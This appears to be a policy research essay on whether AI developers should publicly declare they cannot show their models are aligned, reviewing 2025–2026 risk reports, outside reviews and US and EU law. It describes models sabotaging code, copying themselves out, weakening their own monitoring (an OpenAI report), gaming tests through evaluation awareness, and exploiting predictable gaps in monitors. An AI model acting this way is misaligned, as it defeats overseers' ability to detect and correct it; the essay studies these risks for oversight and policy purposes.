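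Karnofsky works for a company for which a pause would be very expensive, but people with quite different views have made similar predictions. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that if Anthropic paused because of its old policy, "it would just look like you sabotaged yourself". Greenblatt also distinguishes a missing safety case from evidence of danger. In his post, he predicts that some companies would try to make a public case for the risk if they had clear evidence of it, but that none is likely to refrain from building AI that outperforms the best human experts just because it cannot make a strong safety case. He worries that some researchers are designing tests that would not change anyone's actions if the model failed them.

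These are all predictions, but one announcement offers a little evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its new model needed stronger protections against weapons misuse. It later reported that some other companies had introduced similar filters, but that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the US federal level. The announcement may have had little to do with those filters, because the other companies had their own test results to worry about. Anthropic had also announced a solution along with the problem, which gave governments less reason to act. On balance, this slightly favours Karnofsky, at least on how governments respond.

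The phrase "crying wolf" fits some admissions better than others. Under METR's clause, a company would announce an immediate danger, and people might reasonably stop listening if several years then passed without a disaster. A company that declares it cannot meet a standard says only that it cannot tell whether there is a danger, so several years without a disaster would not prove it wrong.

On the other hand, people may find such an admission easy to ignore. Greenblatt points out that a company might have an 80% chance of being safe and still find it very hard to know whether it is. It could truthfully publish both the 80% estimate and its failure to meet the standard. Newspapers might then report either that the company thinks its AI is probably fine or that it accepts a one in five chance of disaster.

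Declarations might also become routine. Greenblatt gives frontier companies less than a 20% chance of making a very strong safety case if they build AI that outperforms the best human experts within four years. His standard is strict, a total existential risk of perhaps 0.25% over the company's lifetime, but if he is roughly right, most honest companies would have to declare inability. Readers might pay little attention after the first few declarations.

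The best reply to Karnofsky is that a declaration could matter later even if everyone ignores it at first. Suppose a company declares in 2027 that it cannot rule out its model hiding sabotage across hundreds of small code changes. The company carries on, and the story disappears within a week. Two years later, engineers at another company discover this kind of sabotage before it has done irreparable damage. Legislators would then have a dated statement showing that the problem was foreseeable, which part of the safety argument had failed, and what the company thought would fix it. The industry would find it harder to say that nobody could have known. If the company had published a similar statement for each new model, legislators could also see whether it had made any progress.

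Karnofsky partly agrees. He still has some hope that, if the political environment changes, companies can help future regulation by saying what it would take to make AI safe. The disagreement is largely about whether an admission does any good before the political environment changes.

The reply holds only if people can still act on the record after the first serious incident. The admission could also weaken the company's warnings. If several developers say they cannot meet the standard, keep selling their models for five years and nothing terrible happens, many people will conclude that the standard was too strict, even though the companies never predicted a disaster.

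What happened after a specific declaration would be better evidence. If officials asked the other developers the same question within a year, or those developers answered it unprompted, Karnofsky would have been too pessimistic. If nobody in government mentioned the declaration, he would have been right about the short term. Showing that the company had cried wolf, and not just been ignored, would require evidence that officials trusted its later warnings less.

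The reply also needs a deadline, or its supporters can always say that the record will matter eventually. A fair test would be the next time legislators seriously took up misalignment, whether after an incident or a change of government. The record would have been worth building if they drew on earlier declarations when questioning companies and writing rules, but not if they wrote the same rules they would have written without it.

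Researchers could learn something sooner from a randomised survey of legislative staff. One group would read that a company cannot show its model is safe, another that the company has found the risk to be high, and a third that it cannot show its model is safe and has paused. Researchers could then compare which policies each group supports. The survey would be cheap, but it would only measure opinions at the time of the survey. In the five-company example, the declaration has to make an actual rule 20 percentage points more likely, and people can support a rule in a survey without doing anything to pass it.

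## How close developers have come to such a declaration

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have made a full declaration of inability about misalignment. Anthropic has come closest, partly because it has published the most. Between October 2025 and August 2026, it released five assessments of the risk from misaligned models. It concluded each time that the risk was low or very low, but it became less sure as the models improved.

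### The assessments that found very low risk

Anthropic wrote its first assessment, the pilot sabotage report, as practice for duties it might later face under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Bowman and colleagues judged the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 to be very low but not fully negligible. METR read drafts with and without redactions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, with one disagreement that slightly reduced METR's confidence.

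In February 2026 Anthropic reached almost the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed again, but it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main worry was the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic tests and audits a model for bad behaviour. Evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and it suspected that more remained undiscovered.

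METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but a developer can't have it when deciding whether to release a model. It also shows little about a model that is waiting for a better opportunity.

Later that month, Anthropic published its first Risk Report, which covered the whole company rather than one model and gave sabotage the same rating. Anthropic described two extreme cases. It would consider catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably complete complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work. If models routinely did large pieces of technical work with very little oversight, as senior engineers do, it would consider the danger "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how well people monitored them.

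In the first case, a developer can argue that the risk is low without knowing much about the model's goals. As its models get closer to the second case, the developer has to rely more on evidence about their goals and on catching any misbehavior.

In an April update on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It believed it would have to speed up its work on protections to keep the risk low. It also saw an achievable path to significant improvement, at least for the alignment failures it had already identified.

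### A probably true conclusion that Anthropic had not shown

In this period, METR came nearest to announcing that a developer had failed to make its case. In a separate chapter of the February Risk Report on automated research, Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR did not think the evidence adequately supported this.

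METR objected to the staff survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

In a hypothetical survey, a company asks 20 of its researchers whether a model could replace a colleague, and all 20 say no. By the usual 5% convention, up to 14% of the research staff might still say yes. If one of the 20 never answered, the limit rises to about 15%. Reporting 20 answers instead of 19 barely changes the arithmetic, but it can make a reader wonder whether anyone checked the other figures.

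A bigger survey would solve only part of the problem. METR pointed out that AI might substantially speed up AI research well before it could do all of that research, and that Anthropic's overall argument missed this possibility. Even if every employee correctly said that the model couldn't replace them, their research might still be going dangerously fast.

METR said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what people had learned since the release of Opus 4.6. METR had tested the model, and nobody had publicly reported it automating a major field. Anthropic planned changes to the chapter, but the updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

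The conclusion was probably true, but Anthropic had not shown it. If Anthropic had said the same about its own argument on misalignment, that would have been a declaration of inability. But METR's finding was about a different risk, and the remedies were feasible. METR recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

### The argument of August 2026

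Anthropic made its most detailed argument about misalignment in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers its models as of 15 July. The misalignment chapter focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe. For example, a model might hold back effort on safety research, poison the training data of its successors, copy itself out of the company and run on its own, or undermine decisions inside a major government.

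Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds: the misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It breaks down the risk from each kind in the same way:

risk = chance that it exists × harm it would do × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The three results add up to the risk from these eight routes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim review of the document, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which is true by definition but of little use unless someone can measure the terms.

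Known misalignment certainly exists, so Anthropic argues that it does little harm. Unknown pervasive misalignment would be hard to contain, so Anthropic mainly argues that it very probably doesn't exist. Anthropic is less confident about misalignment that depends on context, but argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably limit it.

Nearly everything depends on the first of the eight claims, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Such capabilities would let a model deliberately undermine the oversight people rely on. The evidence is that, in tests, the models do badly at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of what they write, and at disguising their actions. Finding no misbehaviour is much less reassuring if models can hide it, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail too.

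Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company puts the chance of unnoticed pervasive misalignment at 1% and expects its safeguards to miss 40% of the resulting harm. Multiplying the two gives 0.4%. If the company is wrong in claiming that the model is not good at hiding, that one mistake makes two of the three terms worse. The company might have to raise the first number to 10%, because clean tests would no longer mean much, and the second to 90%, because its monitors would miss most of what the model did. The product would then be 9%, more than 22 times as high.

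The argument about safeguards also depends on what models can hide. For most threats inside the company, Anthropic reasons that a model would need several attempts, that some would occur under automated monitoring, and that Anthropic would notice at least one and stop the rest. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one in 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, compared with 10% if the model needs only one attempt.

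The monitoring has gaps. According to Mowshowitz, one of the two main monitors reads a quarter of the potentially risky traffic from the most common coding tools. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it discarded most of the genuine ones. Researchers read about 50 of the remaining transcripts a week. Anthropic will probably still catch a model that keeps trying if the second stage drops genuine alarms at random, but if it drops them in a pattern, a model that has guessed the pattern could try 20 times with little more risk of being caught than if it tried once. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps.

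The monitors also rely heavily on the models' written reasoning. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic disclosed that grading during training had put pressure on this reasoning, and Mowshowitz thinks there was quite a lot of that pressure. A model that scores higher when its reasoning looks acceptable may learn to make it look acceptable, whatever the model is actually doing.

### From "very low" to "low"

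In August Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to the recent break-ins during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as writing that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and interprets the change as a response to uncertainty, not to new evidence.

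But Anthropic's argument relies on noticing when something goes wrong, and the incidents were evidence about how quickly it does. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic found the first three break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review about 141,000 test transcripts. Even if Anthropic is right that its models have no hidden goals, it could still have learned that its monitoring is worse than it thought.

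Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic's risk ratings are inconsistent. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately created misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the total could not have been "very low". He is inclined to call it "medium", but he admits that none of these terms is strictly defined. A reader therefore can't tell whether going from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

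The two ratings also cover slightly different things. In February, Anthropic included catastrophes that began with a model's honest mistake in a high-stakes setting. In August, it narrowed the threat to misaligned behaviour and excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code, according to Mowshowitz. The rating rose even though it covered fewer causes of catastrophe.

### The limitations Anthropic states

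In section 2.16 of the August report, Anthropic comes close to naming a step of its argument that fails. It lists four ways it could be wrong:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Their capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.
- Evaluation awareness might be more common than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

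Mowshowitz shares the concern about sudden changes. He argues that people often put off a risky move until they think it will work or are about to lose the chance, and that a model smart enough to see the risks might do the same. Its record could then stay clean long after it had become able to do serious harm.

Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes two responses by Anthropic to the worry about evaluation awareness. The company is making tests more realistic, partly by building them from transcripts of real internal work. It also wants to keep arguments that do not depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in actual use. But Anthropic says models may also understand their monitoring better than researchers believe, which would weaken the argument from monitoring as well as the one from tests.

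Evaluation awareness has become more common since August. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that a newer model, Mythos 5.2, was treating a situation as a test. It linked those signs to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does.

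That missing estimate matters more than the percentage. If 43% of the tests simply didn't count, the upper bound on the model's failure rate would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.43), or about 1.75. A company could make up for that by running more tests, but not if the model recognised nearly all the tests in which it had something to gain by misbehaving, and had little to gain in most of the remaining 57%.

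Anthropic says that each of the four problems might make its argument fail, but not that any of them has. It concludes that the risk is low, which is not quite the same as making the strong argument against sabotage that it recommends to the industry.

Mowshowitz accepts several of Anthropic's conclusions about its current models, but he had expected better arguments, so Anthropic's document left him slightly less confident that the risk is low. Another company could have published the same evidence, with the same four limitations, and announced that the evidence fell short of the standard. Whether such a document counts as a successful argument or an admission of failure depends partly on how strict a standard the company sets.

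### Model 2

Anthropic also had a model, Model 2, that it did not intend to release and described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Model 2 scored 62.8% on an internal test of finding the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic had already solved, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff.

A company might well withhold a model it couldn't show to be safe, but it may also withhold one for other reasons. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors. Axios notes that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Outsiders can learn little about alignment from the decision unless they know which reason applied.

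Keeping a model inside the company also does little to reduce the risk this chapter covers. Anthropic itself argues that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside use than from internal use.

Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it internally, and at first used it only in places with better controls. By Mowshowitz's account, reviews at this stage are much shorter than the main assessment and consist mostly of discussions between the people responsible, based largely or entirely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. METR had found it reassuring that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks, but there will be no such evidence for a model that the public never uses.

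### What outside reviewers could check

METR published its review of the misalignment chapter on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic described, but could not check that evidence against the underlying records. In a heading apparently about this review, Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

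Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR did not change its conclusions in response to Anthropic's feedback. Still, readers of a favourable review can't be sure that an unfavourable one would have been published under the same terms.

METR had better terms for its November review of the chapter on automated research. It had extensive non-public data, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted parts. Under these terms, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold for automated research. METR did agree that the risk was low, and its better access makes that agreement more informative, though the access may not have caused the disagreement.

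Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment chapter and published the review, including Claude's concern that Anthropic might have trained its models towards the things it later measured. If so, good results would be weaker evidence of how the models behave elsewhere. An AI system is an odd choice to review an argument about whether AI systems can be trusted, but Anthropic did publish an objection to its own case.

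### Admissions outside the risk reports

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will keep meeting the recommended standard. Unlike the April update, this is an admission about method, because more time would not help if models had learned to detect and manipulate the tests. But it concerns future models in general, and a company can admit that it might fail without ever having to announce that it has failed.

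OpenAI's most relevant statement came in October 2026, when it said it had no satisfying explanation for why some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. This is evidence against a claim in its 2025 framework that the surrounding system would stop a misaligned model from doing harm. OpenAI left outsiders to work out what the behaviour meant for its safety argument. It would have come much closer to a declaration if it had named a model for which it could no longer support the claim, and said what it would do with that model until it could.

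Delaying a model is a bigger sacrifice than admitting to a puzzle, but outsiders may learn less from it. In November, OpenAI described delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says the company was waiting for stronger cybersecurity safeguards and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. Anthropic made that sacrifice to stop people from misusing the models. Another company might delay a model for just as long because it couldn't rule out sabotage, and outsiders would need an explanation to tell the two cases apart.

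Senior people at both companies have also issued broader warnings. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which included a proposal for coordination, in November. These warnings can reach far more people than a 186-page risk assessment, but readers can't learn from them whether either company had a strong argument that its newest model would not sabotage the company's work.

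On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. This comes closer to a declaration because the employees had particular models in mind. But they do not speak for their companies, and they may have been worried about criminals misusing the models rather than about misalignment. If they had said which part of the misalignment argument they thought was failing, outsiders could have asked the companies to respond.

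The table compares the main statements with what a useful declaration would contain.

| Statement | Verdict on current models | Closest it comes to a declaration | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, October 2025 | Very low risk | Accepts that the risk is not fully negligible | A failure to meet a standard |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Very low risk | Sets out its argument for a named model | A step that fails |
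| Anthropic's first Risk Report, February 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage | Describes conditions that would make sabotage plausible | A step that fails |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Very low risk, but higher than before | Says its work on protections must speed up | A failure to meet a standard |
| Anthropic's second Risk Report, August 2026 | Low risk | Names four ways its argument could be wrong | A statement that any of them has defeated the argument |
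| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | None | Says future models may defeat its tests | A present failure with a named model |
| OpenAI on its agents, October 2026 | None on overall risk | Admits it cannot explain a relevant behaviour | A link to a safety standard |

Anthropic may find its next Risk Report harder to write because it has since said that it has met its threshold for automated research, and it recommends very high standards of evidence about misalignment at that threshold.

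Anthropic had also planned to finish several protections by the time it got there, including comprehensive logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for problems, and ambitious research projects on security. Mowshowitz thought in August that Anthropic was not close to finishing these, and that even all of them together would not be enough. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next one is due by about mid-February 2027. If the argument is not ready by then, Anthropic will have to decide whether to say so.

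## What a regulator can infer from a declaration and do with it

If Anthropic or another developer said that it could not make its safety argument, officials would have to decide how much to conclude from the admission and from other companies' silence. Both judgements depend on how likely a developer was to make such an admission.

### Declarations and silence as evidence

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A regulator gives a 30% chance to the hypothesis that nobody can show, using present methods, that a leading model is aligned. If the hypothesis is true, the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that a leading developer would declare that it cannot show this, rather than keep quiet or persuade itself that its argument worked. If the hypothesis is false, a developer might still declare this because it started late or made a mistake, but the regulator puts the chance of that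 at only 5%.

In 1,000 such situations, the hypothesis would be true in 300, and the developer would make a declaration in 120 of those. It would be false in the other 700, and the developer would make a declaration in 35 of those. The hypothesis would therefore be true in 120 of the 155 situations with a declaration, so a regulator who hears one should raise the estimate from 30% to about 77%. It would be true in 180 of the 845 situations without a declaration, so silence should lower the estimate to about 21%.

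The regulator might be wrong about how developers behave. Declaring could harm developers so much that hardly any of them would do it, or it could be easy publicity that many would welcome.

| Assumption | Chance of declaring if true | Chance of declaring if false | Estimate after a declaration | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.40 | 0.05 | 77% | 21% |
| Declaring is very costly | 0.05 | 0.005 | 81% | 29% |
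| Declaring is cheap publicity | 0.60 | 0.40 | 39% | 22% |

When a developer stands to lose a lot by declaring, a declaration is still strong evidence, but the regulator would receive one less than 2% of the time. Silence lowers the regulator's estimate by only about one percentage point, because nearly every developer would stay silent whatever it knew. An official would therefore be wrong to conclude from three years without a declaration that the companies had the problem under control.

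Silence from several companies is weaker evidence than their number suggests. If five developers each decided independently, their silence would lower the estimate from 30% to about 4% with the numbers in the first example, but only to about 25% with the costly numbers. The companies' decisions are not independent, because they use similar methods and face similar pressure from investors and lawyers, so the 4% is too low.

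A declaration is convincing to the extent that a developer is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. In the first example, the developer is eight times as likely to make it when it is true, and in the publicity example only one and a half times as likely. Suppose a penalty made declarations ten times rarer in both cases, cutting the probability from 0.40 to 0.04 when the declaration is true and from 0.05 to 0.005 when it is false. Each declaration would still raise the regulator's estimate to 77%. A deterrent makes declarations more credible only if it puts off a larger share of companies with nothing to admit than of companies with a real problem.

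A declaration may also be weaker evidence if it doesn't say whether the company lacks time or a method. If companies that had merely started late often made such declarations, the 0.05 might rise to 0.20, and hearing one would raise the estimate to only 46%.

None of these percentages is the chance that the model is dangerous. A regulator could be 77% sure of the hypothesis and still think the model is probably harmless.

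### The objection that admissions are publicity

A company that says nobody can prove its model safe is also telling customers that the model is very powerful. It may also hope for rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

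Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the two sides really disagreed about the technology. But a sincere company can still benefit from its warnings. Albergotti also reports the view of the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but calls the company hypocritical because it gains from presenting safety as a problem while continuing to build AI.

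Amodei has defended Anthropic by listing things it did for safety that cost it business. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says the company supported California's AI safety law when regulation was very unpopular and refuses to sell to companies controlled from China. He also says Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. He concedes that a critic could suggest a hidden motive for each of these actions.

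Amodei was answering the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose own list included a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that later leaked. Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better.

A regulator can ask whether a company without a real problem would have made the same statement, without having to settle what Amodei's motives are. The statement is easy to explain as advertising if it appears in a launch announcement beside record test scores, but hard to explain that way if the company takes the model off its most sensitive work the same week and warns its investors. It also helps if the company names the step of its argument that fails, because outsiders can check that detail and most customers won't find it very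 appealing.

### Two ways to read a retreat

Karnofsky considered a similar problem when Anthropic dropped the language implying that it would pause. He thought regulators might read the change in either of two ways:

- Companies keep describing what safe AI would require but do not plan to do it themselves, so their safety talk is cheap and governments should not base policy on it.
- Companies cannot keep the risk low without help from regulation, so governments cannot leave the matter to them.

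Karnofsky believes both are mostly true. He also thinks it counts in favour of the change that it sends regulators an accurate message.

A declaration can be accurate even if the company making it has no plans to act first. For example, a factory owner may be right that the river will stay dirty until the law makes every factory install filters, and still have no plans to install one before then. A regulator who hears this should give little weight to the owner's promises, but the filters might still be a good idea.

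One way to judge a company is by whether it campaigns for the rules it says it needs. Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation, and that its efforts seemed to fall short. In June Amodei called for the government to have the power to block model releases, and he says people attacked Anthropic intensely for it. That supports the more favourable reading of Anthropic's behaviour, but the leaked draft bill counts against it.

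A company that declares "We cannot keep the risk low without regulation" might mean that good safeguards exist but cost too much for one company to adopt while its rivals do not. A rule that applied to everyone would solve that problem. The company might instead mean that nobody has a method that works, in which case a rule requiring a strong safety argument would effectively ban the model until someone found such a method. Legislators need to know which of these the company means, because otherwise they could vote for what they took to be an expensive safety requirement and stop the industry without meaning to.

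### Where a declaration would go under current law

As of 2 December 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). California's main law on catastrophic risk is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies, and a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how to fulfil them.

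The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. The table describes the July version.

None of the four has a form for declaring inability, so a company would have to include the declaration in a report that serves another purpose.

| | Where the declaration would go | Duty to act | Who may see it | Maximum penalty for concealment |
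|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and a public report when a model launches | Only if the company's own framework contains one | Officials who need to know; the public sees the launch report, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and a public report at launch | Only if the company's own framework contains one | The office, which also publishes an annual report; the public sees the launch report | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
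| EU Code of Practice | A report to the European Commission's AI Office before the model goes on the market | The company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable | The AI Office; in some cases the public gets a summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | A summary to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, normally every three months, and a public report at launch | Only if the company's own framework contains one | Officials who need to know and state attorneys general who opt in; the public sees the launch report, with redactions | $1 million per violation per day |

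The American measures also require companies to report critical safety incidents quickly. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring could count as an incident, but a company's failure to make an argument would not, because nothing has happened yet.

#### California and New York

A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The regular summaries that companies send the state cover the risk from internal use of their own models, where sabotage could do much of its damage. But the state doesn't have to act on them. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. A company could therefore admit to a few state officials that it had no strong argument, and neither the public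 nor its competitors would find out.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company's framework promised to stop work when the argument failed, the attorney general could seek to penalize the company for carrying on. That risk gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Calvin complains that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, and Amodei replies that the company needs the flexibility.

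The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that reported low risk after its own reviewers had rejected the argument might well be breaking the law, but one that had sincerely convinced itself of a weak argument would probably be safe as long as its belief was reasonable. Outside checks might catch more of these cases. In September, California passed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

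New York's law now closely resembles California's. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Even that ban might not have applied to a company that declared it couldn't meet an alignment standard, because such a declaration doesn't establish that the risk is unreasonable.

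#### The European Union

The European code comes much closer to requiring an affirmative case, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Loss of control is one of the risks they must consider. A company that could not reach that conclusion would have to restrict the model, add protections or assess it again before going ahead.

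The company's report to the AI Office must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company for supplying misleading information.

The code has weaknesses. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company close to failing could loosen them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused. The report is due before a model goes on the market, so a company might never have to file one for a model it uses only internally. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that California and the European code require. Anthropic could therefore fairly easily repeat an admission from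 one of them in its official filings.

#### The federal bills

Like California's law, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the company challenged it. A company in the zone of ambiguity has no evidence that the risk is high, so its declaration would give the Secretary little basis for an order.

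The bill would also require the largest developers to hire licensed outside reviewers, who would report to the government at least every six months. The reviewers would have to describe anything that limited their ability to assess the company, so they might say they could not judge the risk even if the company did not admit this about itself. But reviewers would assess whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with large enough benefits could pass even though nobody could show that its risk was low.

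The bill would stop states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says this provision targets the laws in California and New York and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315. Overriding these laws would make it easier for a company to hide its doubts about an unreleased model. California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them, but the bill's ban on false statements by developers covers only the public launch report. A company that wrote a misleading confidential summary could still face prosecution under the general law against lying to federal agencies, but prosecutors would have to prove that it lied knowingly.

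This part of the bill is changing. On 19 November Trahan released an outline under which stricter state laws would stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

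*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft of a bill under negotiation in the Senate. The draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Under that duty, a court could ask whether a careful company would have gone ahead after admitting that it had no strong safety argument.

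The Trump administration has also tried to override state laws with an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. None of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

### Lawmakers' reactions to the Axios report

The Axios report of 24 November, about employees who thought their companies' strongest models were unsafe to release, is a small test of whether officials would act on a declaration. Officials began reacting within a day. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly called for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, and that Senator Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to wait until next year. Senator Chris Van Hollen told Congress to step up, and Senator Bernie Sanders demanded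 a pause in advanced AI development. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees.

This is more concern than Karnofsky expected anyone to show, but his prediction was for a political climate like that of early 2026. By late November, Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and in an exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

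Some of these politicians would probably have said much the same without the Axios report. In August Sanders had already told AI companies to pause, and Casar had led a group of House Democrats who wanted the companies' chief executives to testify under oath, as Common Dreams' *Progressive Caucus Chair Leads Demand for AI CEOs to Testify* reported. Their reactions in November are therefore weak evidence of what the report changed. Trahan's new outline isn't evidence of the report's effect, because she released it five days before Axios published its story.

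Mills quotes only Democrats and Sanders, an independent, so it is unclear how Republicans reacted. In September, the Republicans Ted Cruz and Nathaniel Moran had joined the calls for action when the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly about losing control of AI.

The lawmakers in these reports mostly asked for general measures, such as safeguards, oversight or a pause. In their quoted statements, none of them asked either company whether it could make a strong argument that a particular model was safe. That may be because Axios reported employees' fears rather than a company's failure to meet a named standard. After an actual declaration, asking that question would be more informative than expressing further alarm.

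### What a regulator could do next

A declaration is most useful when it changes what a regulator should do. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and saves $10 billion if the hypothesis from the first example is true. The measure is worth taking whenever the probability of the hypothesis is above 10%, so the regulator should take it at the initial estimate of 30%, before any company has said anything. Another measure also costs $1 billion but saves only $2 billion, so the probability has to be above 50%. The declaration that raised the estimate to 77% would justify this second measure, but the one that was probably publicity would not, because it raised the estimate only to 39%.

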